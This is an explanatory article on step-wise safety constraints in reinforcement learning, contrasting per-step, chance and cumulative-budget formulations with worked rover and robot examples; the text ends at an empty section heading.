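# Step-Wise Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning

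## Background: states, policies, and expected totals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It takes an action, observes what happens, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to score better. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid danger. Designers can write this requirement as a limit on risk at every step or as a limit on a total over time. Much of this work concerns machines that can break or hurt people, such as robots, drones and cars. Researchers have since asked whether the same methods could keep a long series of decisions fair, such as a bank's decisions about whom to lend to.

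A Mars rover is the field's stock example. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) models a rover that can drive 20 metres before new instructions reach it from Earth, so it has to choose its own path over ground whose heights it does not know in advance. It can climb a slope of at most 30°. If it tries anything steeper, it fails and may be damaged, and nobody is there to repair it.

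### States, actions and policies

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a) for each state and action, and a distribution over starting states. For the rover, a state can be a cell on a map. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) used a 40-by-30 grid of real Martian elevation data, giving 1,200 states, and allowed the rover five actions: stay, up, down, left and right. In that setting, the risk c(s) of a cell is its slope, and a cell is unsafe if its slope exceeds the threshold τ = 25°.

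"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the rover got there. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the designer chooses what the state includes. If the battery matters, the designer adds its level to the state.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on. The same policy can produce many different trajectories because the effects of actions and the policy's choices can both be random. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. If the number of steps in an episode is fixed, that number is called the horizon.

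For tasks with no natural end, researchers usually multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), discounting keeps the infinite sum finite if the rewards are bounded, and it gives more weight to the near future. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at the next step, so with γ = 0.95 the expected length is about 20 steps. If the horizon is known and finite, γ can be 1.

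### A value computed backwards

The value function of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π from then on:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

Everything after the first term is itself a value, namely the value of the next state, discounted once. That observation gives the Bellman equation:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) ]

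For the best possible policy, the average over actions turns into a maximum over actions:

V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

For example, suppose the rover is on cell A with two moves left, and γ = 1. Driving to cell B always succeeds and earns 1 for a photograph taken on the way. Driving to cell C earns nothing on the way and succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise the wheels spin and the rover stays on A. Drilling earns 2 at B and 5 at C.

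With one move left, the rover's best option at B is to drill, for a reward of 2. At C, it drills for a reward of 5. If it is still at A, it can only drive to B and take the photograph, for a reward of 1. With two moves left at A, driving to B is worth 1 + 2 = 3, and trying for C is worth 0 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. The rover should therefore try for C, and the value of A with two moves left is 4.2.

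This method, called dynamic programming, avoids listing whole routes. On the grid of 1,200 cells with five actions, there are 5²⁰ possible plans of 20 moves, about 95 trillion. The backward pass needs only 1,200 × 5 × 20 = 120,000 small calculations. It works because a total splits into this step's reward plus the rest, and the rest depends only on where the rover is now. The reward the rover has already earned adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

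### Totals and visit frequencies

The expected total of 4.2 can also be calculated from the probability of each move. Under the policy just found, the rover always uses its first move to try to get from A to C. On its second move, it drills at C with probability 0.8 and drives from A to B with probability 0.2. Multiplying each probability by its reward and adding the results gives 1 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. As *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sets out, the expected total for any finite horizon is the probability of each state-action pair at each step times its reward, summed over all pairs and steps.

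With discounting and no fixed end, one number per pair is enough. The discounted visit frequency of a pair is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the factor 1 − γ makes all the frequencies add up to one. Write J(π) for the policy's expected discounted total, averaged over starting states. Then, in the form that *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) uses,

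(1 − γ) J(π) = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a)

with the sum running over all pairs. Some texts, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, among them, leave out the 1 − γ on the left. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the slip matters once there is a limit to respect: a budget of B on the total becomes a budget of (1 − γ)B on the frequency side.

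The right-hand side is linear in the frequencies. If the rover visits a pair twice as often, that pair contributes twice as much, regardless of how often it visits other pairs. The derivation doesn't require r to be a reward, so the expected total of any per-step quantity, such as energy used, slope climbed or damage done, is linear in the same frequencies. If a rover tosses a fair coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow throughout, its expected total is therefore halfway between the expected totals of the two policies. Linearity also makes the search for the best policy a linear program, a well-understood type of optimisation problem. The unknowns are the frequencies, and the main constraint is that visits flowing into a state must match visits flowing out of it.

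Many objectives are not linear in this sense, such as the ratio of one total to another or a measure of how evenly the rover spreads its visits over the map. Milosevic and Scherf (2025) point out in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* that dynamic programming no longer applies when the objective is nonlinear in the frequencies. Such problems can still have solutions, and some stay tractable, including those with a concave objective and convex constraints. But Q-learning, a standard method that learns values from the Bellman equation, fails on them unless it is modified.

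### One run, or the average over runs

The policy's value of 4.2 is an average over trajectories. The rover gets 5 in four out of five trajectories and 1 in the rest, so no single trajectory has a total of 4.2.

For a linear objective the gap doesn't matter, because scoring each run and then averaging gives the same answer as averaging the visit frequencies and then scoring them. For a nonlinear objective the two answers can differ, and *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) proves this with a three-state example. The agent starts in the first state, moves to the second or the third, and stays there for good. The score is the sum of the squared visit frequencies, where lower is better. If γ = 0.9 and the agent chooses by a fair coin flip, the average frequencies are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, which score 0.415.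 But each run visits only one of the last two states, so its frequencies are either 0.1, 0.9 and 0 or 0.1, 0 and 0.9, and it scores 0.82.

The choice between the two readings also affects what the agent has to remember. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, show that when a single run is scored, in some problems every policy that uses only the current state and time step does worse than some policy that also uses the history. For example, a rover that has to spread its visits within one run must keep track of where it has already been.

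The same issue is more serious for safety requirements. In a variant of the example, a failed attempt at C slides the rover onto a 35° bank instead of leaving it on A, and C itself has a slope of 10°. The expected slope after the move is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 35 = 15°. The move therefore satisfies a rule that the expected slope must stay below 25°, even though the rover ends up on the bank one time in five. A rule that the slope must stay below 25° almost surely, meaning with probability 1, forbids the move. A less strict rule requires the slope to stay below 25° with high probability, meaning at least some level chosen beforehand. A level of 75% permits this move, while a level of 95% does not.

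Papers on safe reinforcement learning often use similar names for very different safety constraints. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common formulations. Three constrain an expectation, one bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and three must hold almost surely.

A high-probability safety statement needs to specify whether the probability applies to each step or to the whole run. A rover that is safe with probability 99% at each step, independently, gets through 100 steps without an accident only about 37% of the time. Turchetta and colleagues prove the stronger kind of guarantee, that with at least the chosen probability, every state along the trajectory is safe. Their simulated rover moves exactly as commanded, so the remaining chance of failure comes from noise in its height measurements.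 In their experiments, they relaxed the settings and aimed for safety per iteration because a guarantee over many steps made the rover very cautious.

### When mistakes are part of the method

So far we have taken the policy as given. A learning agent starts without one, and usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, the rewards or the risks either. It has to learn them by exploring, which means taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. A common method is ε-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action that looks best, and with probability ε it picks one at random. Every action therefore keeps a probability of at least ε divided by the number of actions, however bad it has turned out to be.

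A game-playing program can tolerate these random actions, since a lost game is one data point and the next game starts afresh. They are much more dangerous for the rover. With ε = 0.1 and four directions of travel, each direction gets a probability of at least 2.5% at every step. If the rover spends 100 steps beside a slope it cannot survive, the probability that it tries to climb the slope at least once is about 92%. Turchetta and colleagues tested a random strategy of this general type as a comparison on a simulated 120-by-70-metre patch of Mars, and after some exploration it attempted an unsafe action.

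More sophisticated exploration does not by itself make an agent safer. Many algorithms add a bonus to the reward for states and actions that the agent has rarely tried, and one of them, R-MAX, sets the bonus as high as the largest possible reward. This draws the agent towards whatever it knows least about, including steep ground. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, trace the problem to ergodicity, an assumption behind the guarantees of nearly all such methods. Ergodicity means that from any state, some policy eventually leads to any other state, so the agent can recover from every mistake. The assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot fly back to where it took off after a crash. Most physical systems would break before an ordinary algorithm had explored much.

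It therefore matters when a safety requirement begins to apply. A constraint on the finished policy does not limit accidents during training, which may be acceptable if training takes place in an accurate simulator. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of the field more strictly, as satisfying the constraints "during training and deployment". Only the stricter version is of much use for a rover on unmapped ground, because the rover learns on the real slopes. However, the rover can satisfy it trivially by choosing "stay" forever on a flat cell, without learning anything.

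A designer also can't always require learning to be safe with probability 1. Moldovan and Abbeel consider that too restrictive for most environments, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. They instead let the user choose a probability, and require that the agent be able to return to its starting point with at least that probability whenever someone recalls it.

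## What the step-wise constraint requires

Akifumi Wachi and Yanan Sui gave the step-wise constraint a simple form in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the paper behind the 1,200-cell map of Mars. The agent has to collect as much reward as possible without ever entering a state whose risk exceeds a threshold:

maximise E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]

subject to c(sₜ) ≤ τ for every t = 0, 1, 2, …

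The first line is the expected discounted total reward, where the reward depends only on the state. The second line sets a separate condition for each step, and the agent must meet all of them. With τ = 25°, the rover may stand on a slope of exactly 25° but not 26°, however much reward it would get there and however flat the rest of its route is.

Wachi and Sui write the inequality the other way round. Their safety function g(s) is high where the ground is safe, and it must stay at or above a threshold h. Multiplying the inequality by −1 turns one version into the other, with g = −c and h = −τ. Their threshold for Mars is h = −tan 25°, or about −0.466, where tan 25° is the height gained per horizontal metre. A 20° slope has a safety value of −0.364 and meets the threshold, while a 30° slope has a value of −0.577 and falls below it.

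The constraint contains no probability because every action in this model has one certain result. A policy therefore produces exactly one trajectory from a given starting cell, and that trajectory either respects the threshold or doesn't. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Safe Score Matching* (2026) also assume deterministic motion, and both require a function of the state to stay at or below zero at every step. If that function is c(s) − τ, the requirement is the same as Wachi and Sui's.

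As with Turchetta and colleagues' rover, the uncertainty is in the risk. The agent has to learn the risk from noisy measurements, so it can still break the constraint by mistake. Wachi and Sui also prove that, with high probability, every state the agent visits is safe. Their proof assumes that the agent starts in states it knows to be safe and that risk varies smoothly from place to place.

Papers also differ on which steps "every t" covers, even when they write the constraint the same way. Wachi and Sui require safety throughout learning, from the rover's first move. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, require the finished policy to be safe at every step but accept violations during training.

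### Certainty at each step

Once actions have random results, the designer has to decide what the inequality means across a policy's many possible trajectories. The strictest answer is that it must hold almost surely:

Pr[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ τ ] = 1 for every t

The risk may depend on the action as well as the state, since crossing loose gravel at speed is more dangerous than crossing it slowly. The survey of constraint formulations by Wachi and colleagues puts Wachi and Sui's problem in this class. Any positive probability of a violation breaks the constraint, even one in a billion runs.

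When the allowed probability of a violation is zero, applying that limit to each step is equivalent to applying it to the whole run. If the probability is zero at every step, the probability of a violation anywhere in the run is at most the sum of those probabilities, which is also zero. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) therefore states the requirement for a whole episode, so that an acceptable policy must have zero probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

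The threshold can also change over time, with τₜ in place of τ. The survey's example is a car that passes from one speed limit to another. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, study this version and assume that the agent learns each threshold only when the step arrives. The threshold may then be too low for any available action to meet. If τₜ = 0.1 and every available action has a risk of 0.5, the agent has no safe choice. To deal with this, they assume that the best policy always keeps some margin below the threshold, and that the agent can make an emergency stop, which returns it to the start. They concede that such stops may be too expensive in hazardous places, where a person would have to fetch the machine.

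*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates a changing threshold at each step from what is left of a total budget, so the threshold need not be set from outside.

### Averages at each step

A much weaker constraint limits the average risk at each step:

E[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ τₜ for every t

The average covers all the trajectories the policy could produce. This rule allowed the rover to try for C with an expected slope of 15°, although it landed on a 35° bank one time in five. The constraint applies to each step separately, but at each step the safe runs can offset the dangerous ones.

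Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use a version between this one and the almost-sure constraint. They require E[ cₜ | sₜ ] ≤ τ, so the average risk must be low enough given the agent's current state. Runs in which the rover reaches flat ground no longer offset the risk when it is on the bank. The constraint still averages over the policy's random choices. If one action in a state has risk 1 and another has risk 0, the policy may choose the first with a probability of at most τ. If the risk depends only on the state, there is nothing left to average, and the constraint becomes the almost-sure one.

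A constraint's name doesn't reliably tell you what it requires. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) define a "state-wise constrained Markov decision process" by a hard limit on every transition. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the same name for a limit on the expected cost of each transition. They explain that they use this weaker limit because nobody can guarantee hard safety at every step while the agent is still learning without prior knowledge of how the system behaves.

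Even the weaker version is hard to compute, because each step adds a constraint and computation grows almost with the cube of the horizon. Zhao, Chen and colleagues therefore limit only the expected highest cost along the trajectory. This limit is still an average over runs, but it is stricter than limiting the expected cost at each step, because the worst moment can come at a different step in each run.

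### The chance of ever being unsafe

Suppose a delivery robot makes trips of 1,000 steps. Its risk is c = 1 while it is in a collision and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0.01. Under policy A, the robot crashes in one trip out of 1,000 and stays where it crashed until the trip ends. Under policy B, it has an independent 0.1% chance at each step of brushing against something, after which it drives on.

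Neither policy is safe almost surely, but both are well within the limit on expected risk. The chance that the robot is in a collision at any given step is at most 0.1%, so the expected risk is at most 0.001. However, 0.1% of trips include a collision under policy A, compared with about 63% under policy B, where the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

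A joint chance constraint addresses this directly. It limits the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the run:

Pr[ c(sₜ) > τ for at least one t ] ≤ ξ

where ξ is the failure probability that the designer will accept. With ξ = 1%, policy A passes and policy B fails.

| Constraint | Condition, for every t unless stated | Policy A: a crash in 1 trip in 1,000 | Policy B: a 0.1% risk at each step |
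|---|---|---|---|
| Almost surely | Pr[c(sₜ) ≤ 0.01] = 1 | Fails | Fails |
| In expectation, given the current state | E[c(sₜ) given sₜ] ≤ 0.01 | Fails | Fails |
| In expectation | E[c(sₜ)] ≤ 0.01 | Passes | Passes |
| Joint chance | Pr[c(sₜ) > 0.01 for at least one t] ≤ 0.01 | Passes (0.1%) | Fails (63%) |

When the risk is always 0 or 1, as it is here, the maximum risk in a trip is 1 if there was a collision and 0 if there wasn't, so its expected value is the probability of a collision. In this special case, the limit that Zhao, Chen and colleagues place on the expected maximum risk is a joint chance constraint.

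*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) contrasts joint constraints with individual ones, which require only that the next state be safe with a given probability. The 63% figure depends on the steps being independent. If the same rare fault, such as a misaligned camera, causes every collision, a 0.1% risk at each step could mean that only 0.1% of trips have any collision. If instead every trip has exactly one collision, at a random step, the risk at each step is still 0.1% but every trip fails. The risk per step is therefore a poor guide to the risk per trip unless one also knows how failures cluster.

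The traditional way around this is Boole's inequality: the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the probabilities at each step. To keep the risk per trip below 1% over 1,000 steps, the designer can allow each step a risk of 0.001%. This is always valid but can be much stricter than necessary. Suppose that under policy A the crash always happens halfway through the trip. The robot is then in an unsafe state for about 500 steps in one trip out of 1,000, so the sum is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. This gives a bound of 50% when the actual risk is 0.1%, because the sum counts one crash 500 times.

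Cordiano and colleagues avoid the double counting by adding to the state a marker that records whether the run has been safe so far, which lets them count only the first violation in each run. A run has at most one first violation, so the probabilities of a first violation at each step add up to exactly the probability of ever being unsafe. The policy also needs the marker because the best action in a given position can depend on whether the agent has already failed, since a second failure in the same run does not affect the constraint.

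The approach also works for tasks with no end, provided the risk fades. If the chance of a first violation is 1% at the first step and halves at every later step, the total chance over an infinite run is 2%. If every step instead carried a 1% chance of violation for runs that were still safe, a violation would eventually be certain. Cordiano and colleagues show that the total can stay small even when disturbances have no maximum size, for example in a system whose fluctuations die out as it settles.

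If a constraint permits some probability of failure, the policy that minimises cost may fail as often as the constraint allows, even when it could fail less often. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* that designers usually minimise the average cost of all trajectories, including the unsafe ones. A quadcopter that crashes early uses little battery, so crashes can lower that average. They propose minimising the cost of the safe trajectories only.

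In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) extended an earlier training method to cover joint constraints. They trained policies in simulation, then ran them on a physical humanoid robot and a small physical drone without further training. They prove that, with high probability, a policy that starts out safe stays close to the limit throughout training, but they acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

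### Scoring violations

A yes-or-no constraint does not distinguish between an agent that exceeded the threshold once by a little and one that did so constantly. Xiong and colleagues measure the difference with the violation at each step,

(c(sₜ) − τ)₊ = max{ c(sₜ) − τ, 0 }

and add it up over all the steps of all the episodes so far. The total is zero exactly when every state visited was safe.

The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so steps below the limit cannot offset a step above it. If a rover with a 25° limit crosses slopes of 10°, 35° and 10°, the differences from the limit are −15, +10 and −15. They add up to −20, which looks safe. With the plus sign, the total is 10, all from the middle step. Xiong and colleagues rule out offsetting because a large risk at one step can cause a disaster however safe the other steps are.

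The score is needed because some agents cannot avoid every violation. An agent that starts with no information about the states around it may enter an unsafe one before it learns which are safe, so Xiong and colleagues aim to make total violation grow ever more slowly. They contrast this with earlier work on "expected violation" and wrongly include Wachi and Sui, whose constraint applies to each state and contains no expectation. Both papers assume a safe starting point. The actual difference is that Wachi and Sui's agent knows where each action leads and can estimate a state's risk from measurements at nearby states. In Xiong and colleagues' model, actions have random results that the agent has to learn about, and the risk of one state gives no information about the risk of another.

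The total still loses some information. Ten steps at 26° add up to the same score as one step at 35°, although the rover might survive the ten steps and not the one at 35°. A designer who considers the 35° step much worse can define c so that the risk rises more steeply than the angle.

### Where a hard threshold fits

Most applications that researchers give for step-wise constraints involve accidents the agent cannot undo. Xiong and colleagues mention robots that hit walls or fall into pools of water. Zhao, He and colleagues describe a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. Wachi and Sui add robots at disaster sites and drones learning to hover, for which a tilt of more than 50° might count as unsafe.

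Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues argue that safety "on average" is not enough for planetary rovers, because a single violation may end the mission. They also report that NASA's engineers hope for safety at least with high probability. This is a good argument against limits on expected risk, but it supports a joint chance constraint with a small ξ as much as an almost-sure one. Wachi and colleagues note in their survey that the almost-sure constraint usually leads to lower rewards, because it leaves fewer policies to choose from. If every policy carries some chance of an accident, no policy satisfies the constraint.

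A hard threshold is also the wrong model when no single step causes the harm. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Climbing one steep hill is fine if the rest of the route is easy, so it makes sense to limit the total energy used. In other tasks, an occasional violation is acceptable. *SB-TRPO* (2025) distinguishes these tasks from those that need hard safety, and *FISAR* (2020) explains that per-step limits don't suit them because the designer cannot say in advance at which steps the few violations allowed in an episode should occur.

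Sometimes the harm depends on several steps together. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) describes a vehicle whose average speed over a stretch of road exceeds a limit. No label on the vehicle's current position and speed can capture this, so the paper labels whole trajectories, or parts of them, as safe or unsafe. A designer can sometimes keep the step-wise form by adding information to the state. If cameras measure the average speed between two points, the state can include the distance covered and the time elapsed since the first camera. The risk c(s) is then the average speed when the vehicle passes the second camera and zero everywhere else, and the usual constraint c(sₜ) ≤ τ applies.

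## How it differs from a limit on total cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning limits the total cost of an episode, not the risk at each step. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman developed in a 1999 book of that name. A CMDP is a Markov decision process with a cost c(s, a) for each state and action and a budget B for the expected total. The agent has to

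maximise J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ B

The cost can be damage, energy, or 1 for every step the agent spends in an unsafe state. Some problems have several costs, each with its own budget. A low-cost step can offset a high-cost one, and because the budget applies to the average over episodes, a low-cost episode can also offset a high-cost one.

Expected totals are linear in the visit frequencies, so a budget adds only one linear constraint to the linear program described earlier. If the transition probabilities are known and the problem is small, a computer can solve this program exactly.

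Under a limit on expected total cost, the best policy may have to be random. Suppose the rover can take a short route, which earns 10 and costs 2, or a long one, which earns 4 and costs nothing, and the budget is 1. Always taking the short route exceeds the budget, and always taking the long one earns only 4. If the rover chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected cost is 1 and its expected reward is 7. Kushwaha and colleagues associate such randomness with problems that have several constraints, but in this example a single constraint is enough to require it.

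### A price on cost

Lagrangian methods replace the budget with a price. The agent pays λ for each unit of cost, so its reward becomes r(s, a) − λc(s, a), and for any fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The algorithm then adjusts the price according to how much the agent spends:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + α( C(π) − B ) }

where α is a small step size. Overspending raises the price and underspending lowers it.

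In the example, the short route is worth 10 − 2λ and the long route is worth 4. If λ is below 3, the rover takes the short route and exceeds the cost limit, so λ rises. If λ is above 3, it takes the long route and incurs no cost, so λ falls. As a result, λ hovers around 3, where the two routes are equally good. The latest policy in training may still always take the same route, so the algorithm has to mix policies from different rounds to get the coin toss.

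The penalty per unit of cost also equals the reward gained per unit of extra budget. If the budget rises from 1 to 1.1, the rover can take the short route 55% of the time instead of 50%, which raises its average reward by 0.3, or 3 per unit of budget.

For any penalty λ ≥ 0, the highest penalised total plus λB is an upper bound on the reward of any policy within the budget. Here the bound is max{10 − 2λ, 4} + λ, which has a minimum of 7 at λ = 3. The coin toss achieves a reward of 7, so the lowest bound equals the best achievable reward. This equality is called strong duality, and it means that searching over λ can find that value.

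### Why budgets are still the default

In an April 2026 survey, Kushwaha and colleagues call CMDPs the prevalent formalism in the field. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) also limit the expected total cost in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, although their paper deals with cases where nobody can write down the cost function.

Much of the appeal of a limit on total cost is convenience. As Wachi and colleagues explain, an expected total cost has the same mathematical form as an expected total reward, so the standard tools for learning one also work for the other. The best-known open-source packages mostly implement limits on totals, which makes it easier to start a project with one than with a step-wise limit. He, Zhao and Liu (2023) add in *AutoCost* that methods for protecting every state usually need a model of how the system moves, or other prior knowledge,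 a requirement they consider unrealistic in practice.

None of this shows that a cumulative limit is the right way to describe safety in a given task. Wachi and colleagues themselves consider algorithms for step-wise limits promising in the long run, because they find such limits easier to handle than cumulative ones, both in theory and in practice.

### Ten steps under both limits

The table compares four policies in a 10-step episode without discounting, with a budget of B = 1 and a step-wise threshold of τ = 0.2. It distinguishes a budget that must hold on average from one that must hold in every episode.

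| Cost of the policy | Expected total ≤ 1 | Total ≤ 1 in every episode | Cost ≤ 0.2 at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every step | Meets it (1) | Meets it | Meets it |
| 1 at one step, 0 at the rest | Meets it (1) | Meets it | Fails |
| 1 at every step in one episode in ten, 0 in the others | Meets it (1) | Fails (10 in the bad episodes) | Fails |
| 0.2 at every step | Fails (2) | Fails | Meets it |

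The second and fourth policies show that a policy can meet either kind of limit and still break the other. Which violation matters depends on what the cost measures. If it measures the radiation that a robot's electronics absorb, the fourth policy does twice the permitted damage, and the second may be harmless. If it measures the force of an impact, the second policy may destroy the robot, while the fourth only gives it a series of light knocks.

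The third policy has an expected total cost of exactly 1, although no episode has a total of 1. This pattern is realistic. Li and colleagues argue that total costs in safe reinforcement learning are mostly heavy-tailed, meaning that a few episodes have far higher totals than the rest. They say this happens because one failure tends to cause others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to stay in danger for a while. Such policies are also hard to detect in testing. If a developer runs the third policy for 20 episodes, there is a 12% chance that every episode has zero cost.

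Algorithms do find policies like this. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to balance a simulated double pendulum with a budget on total cost. Controllers trained with two standard methods that limit the average total cost learned to be careful from some starting positions and to pursue reward from others. They met the budget on average, but the cost varied widely between runs, and some runs looked like those of a controller trained with no safety limit.

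### When one limit implies the other

Suppose that an episode has H steps and costs are never negative. If no step costs more than τ, the total is at most Hτ. The step-wise limit therefore guarantees the budget whenever

Hτ ≤ B

In the example, Hτ is 2 and B is 1, so the guarantee fails. A threshold of 0.1 would restore it. For a discounted task with no end, the largest possible total is τ / (1 − γ), and the condition becomes τ ≤ (1 − γ)B. With γ = 0.99 and a budget of 1, τ can be at most 0.01.

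Conversely, if an undiscounted run has a total cost of at most B, no step in it can cost more than B. A budget that holds in every run therefore guarantees the step-wise limit whenever B ≤ τ. Using either limit to enforce the other is stricter than necessary. A threshold of 0.1 forbids a single step of 0.15 even if every other step has zero cost, and a budget of 0.2 over ten steps leaves an average of only 0.02 per step.

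Kushwaha and colleagues describe the step-wise constraint as stricter than the cumulative one, but they use the same limit, d, for both. The step-wise constraint is stricter in that it must hold with certainty, but it can allow a higher total cost. With d = 0.2, for example, a policy that incurs a cost of 0.2 at each of ten steps meets the step-wise limit, but its total cost is ten times what the cumulative limit permits.

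An expected budget B above zero can't guarantee a step-wise limit, because a sufficiently rare violation adds too little to the expected total to exceed the budget. It can still make violations unlikely. Any run with a step above τ has a total above τ, and by Markov's inequality the probability of such a run is at most B/τ. With τ = 0.2, a budget of 0.002 keeps the chance of any violation in the run to at most 1%. A budget of 1 gives a bound of 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

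### A budget of zero

There is a way to write the step-wise constraint as a budget exactly. Instead of adding up the risk, the designer adds up the violations (c(sₜ) − τ)₊ and allows an expected total of zero:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ) − τ )₊ ] ≤ 0

The sum of violations over an episode is never negative, so its expectation is zero only if violations have probability zero. He et al. make the same point for costs in general: limiting the expected total to zero amounts to requiring safety in every state. The equivalence holds only if the limit is exactly zero, because a limit of 0.001 would allow a violation of size 1 in one episode out of a thousand.

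This makes the step-wise problem a CMDP on paper, but it removes something that many learning guarantees rely on. Slater's condition requires at least one policy to be strictly inside the limit, with some budget left over. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) calls the condition mild in practice and uses it to obtain strong duality and a bound on the price. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) gives the bound explicitly. If a policy π̄ stays under the budget by a margin m, and π* is the best policy within the budget, then the right price satisfies

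λ* ≤ ( J(π*) − J(π̄) ) / m

For the rover's two routes, the long route leaves a margin of 1, so the bound is (7 − 4) / 1 = 3, which equals the value found above. If the limit on total violations is zero, no policy can have a margin, because the total is never negative, and the formula divides by zero.

The penalty per unit of violation may now have to be very large. If exceeding the threshold by 0.001 earns an extra reward of 1, the agent will keep doing it until the penalty rate reaches 1,000. In some problems with continuous choices, raising the rate shrinks the violation but never eliminates it. Suppose a drone gains a reward of √x by flying x metres above its ceiling. At penalty rate λ, it maximises √x − λx, so it flies x = 1 / (4λ²) metres too high. That is 2.5 millimetres at a rate of 10 and 0.025 millimetres at a rate of 100.

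With a limit of zero, the usual update can also raise the Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the penalty for violations) but never lower it, because C(π) − 0 is never negative. Many violations early in training can therefore leave the agent permanently overcautious.

A common way to prove that a learned policy has no violations is to train against a slightly tighter limit, so that small errors still fall within the real one. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (2022) does this, but its proof requires the tightening to be smaller than the available margin, which is impossible when the margin is zero. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) shows that no method can ensure zero violation without Slater's condition when the learner works from data gathered by a different policy. It constructs a family of problems in which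 only one policy is safe, and the learner has to get a hidden detail right in every state to identify it.

He and colleagues found the same difficulty in experiments on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. They tested two standard algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, which penalizes cost in its objective, and CPO, which restricts each update so that the predicted cost stays within the limit. With a limit of 0.5 on the average cost per episode, both algorithms brought the cost down to about 0.5. With a limit of zero, both still had violations after training had settled. They observed that the cost oscillates around whatever limit the designer sets. Deviations above and below 0.5 can average out, but cost can't fall below zero, so any deviation from a limit of zero is a violation.

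Setting the limit below zero helped only CPO. With a limit of −1, it reached zero violations but lost a lot of reward, because it could never meet the limit and so optimized only to reduce cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had with a limit of zero. Assigning a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to a hazard gave CPO zero violations but poor rewards, and PPO-Lagrangian nearly zero violations with good rewards.

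They concluded that the trouble lay largely in the cost function, which provided no signal until the robot was already in the hazard. Their method searches for an additional cost by trial and error. It starts with 50 small neural networks, trains agents with each, keeps the best 10% and alters them at random to make the next generation. In all the environments they tested, the resulting agents had no violations once trained and earned about as much reward as before. This is evidence, not a guarantee, that a zero limit can work in practice. The search also requires training so many agents that it only makes sense in a simulator.

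### Keeping the remaining budget in the state
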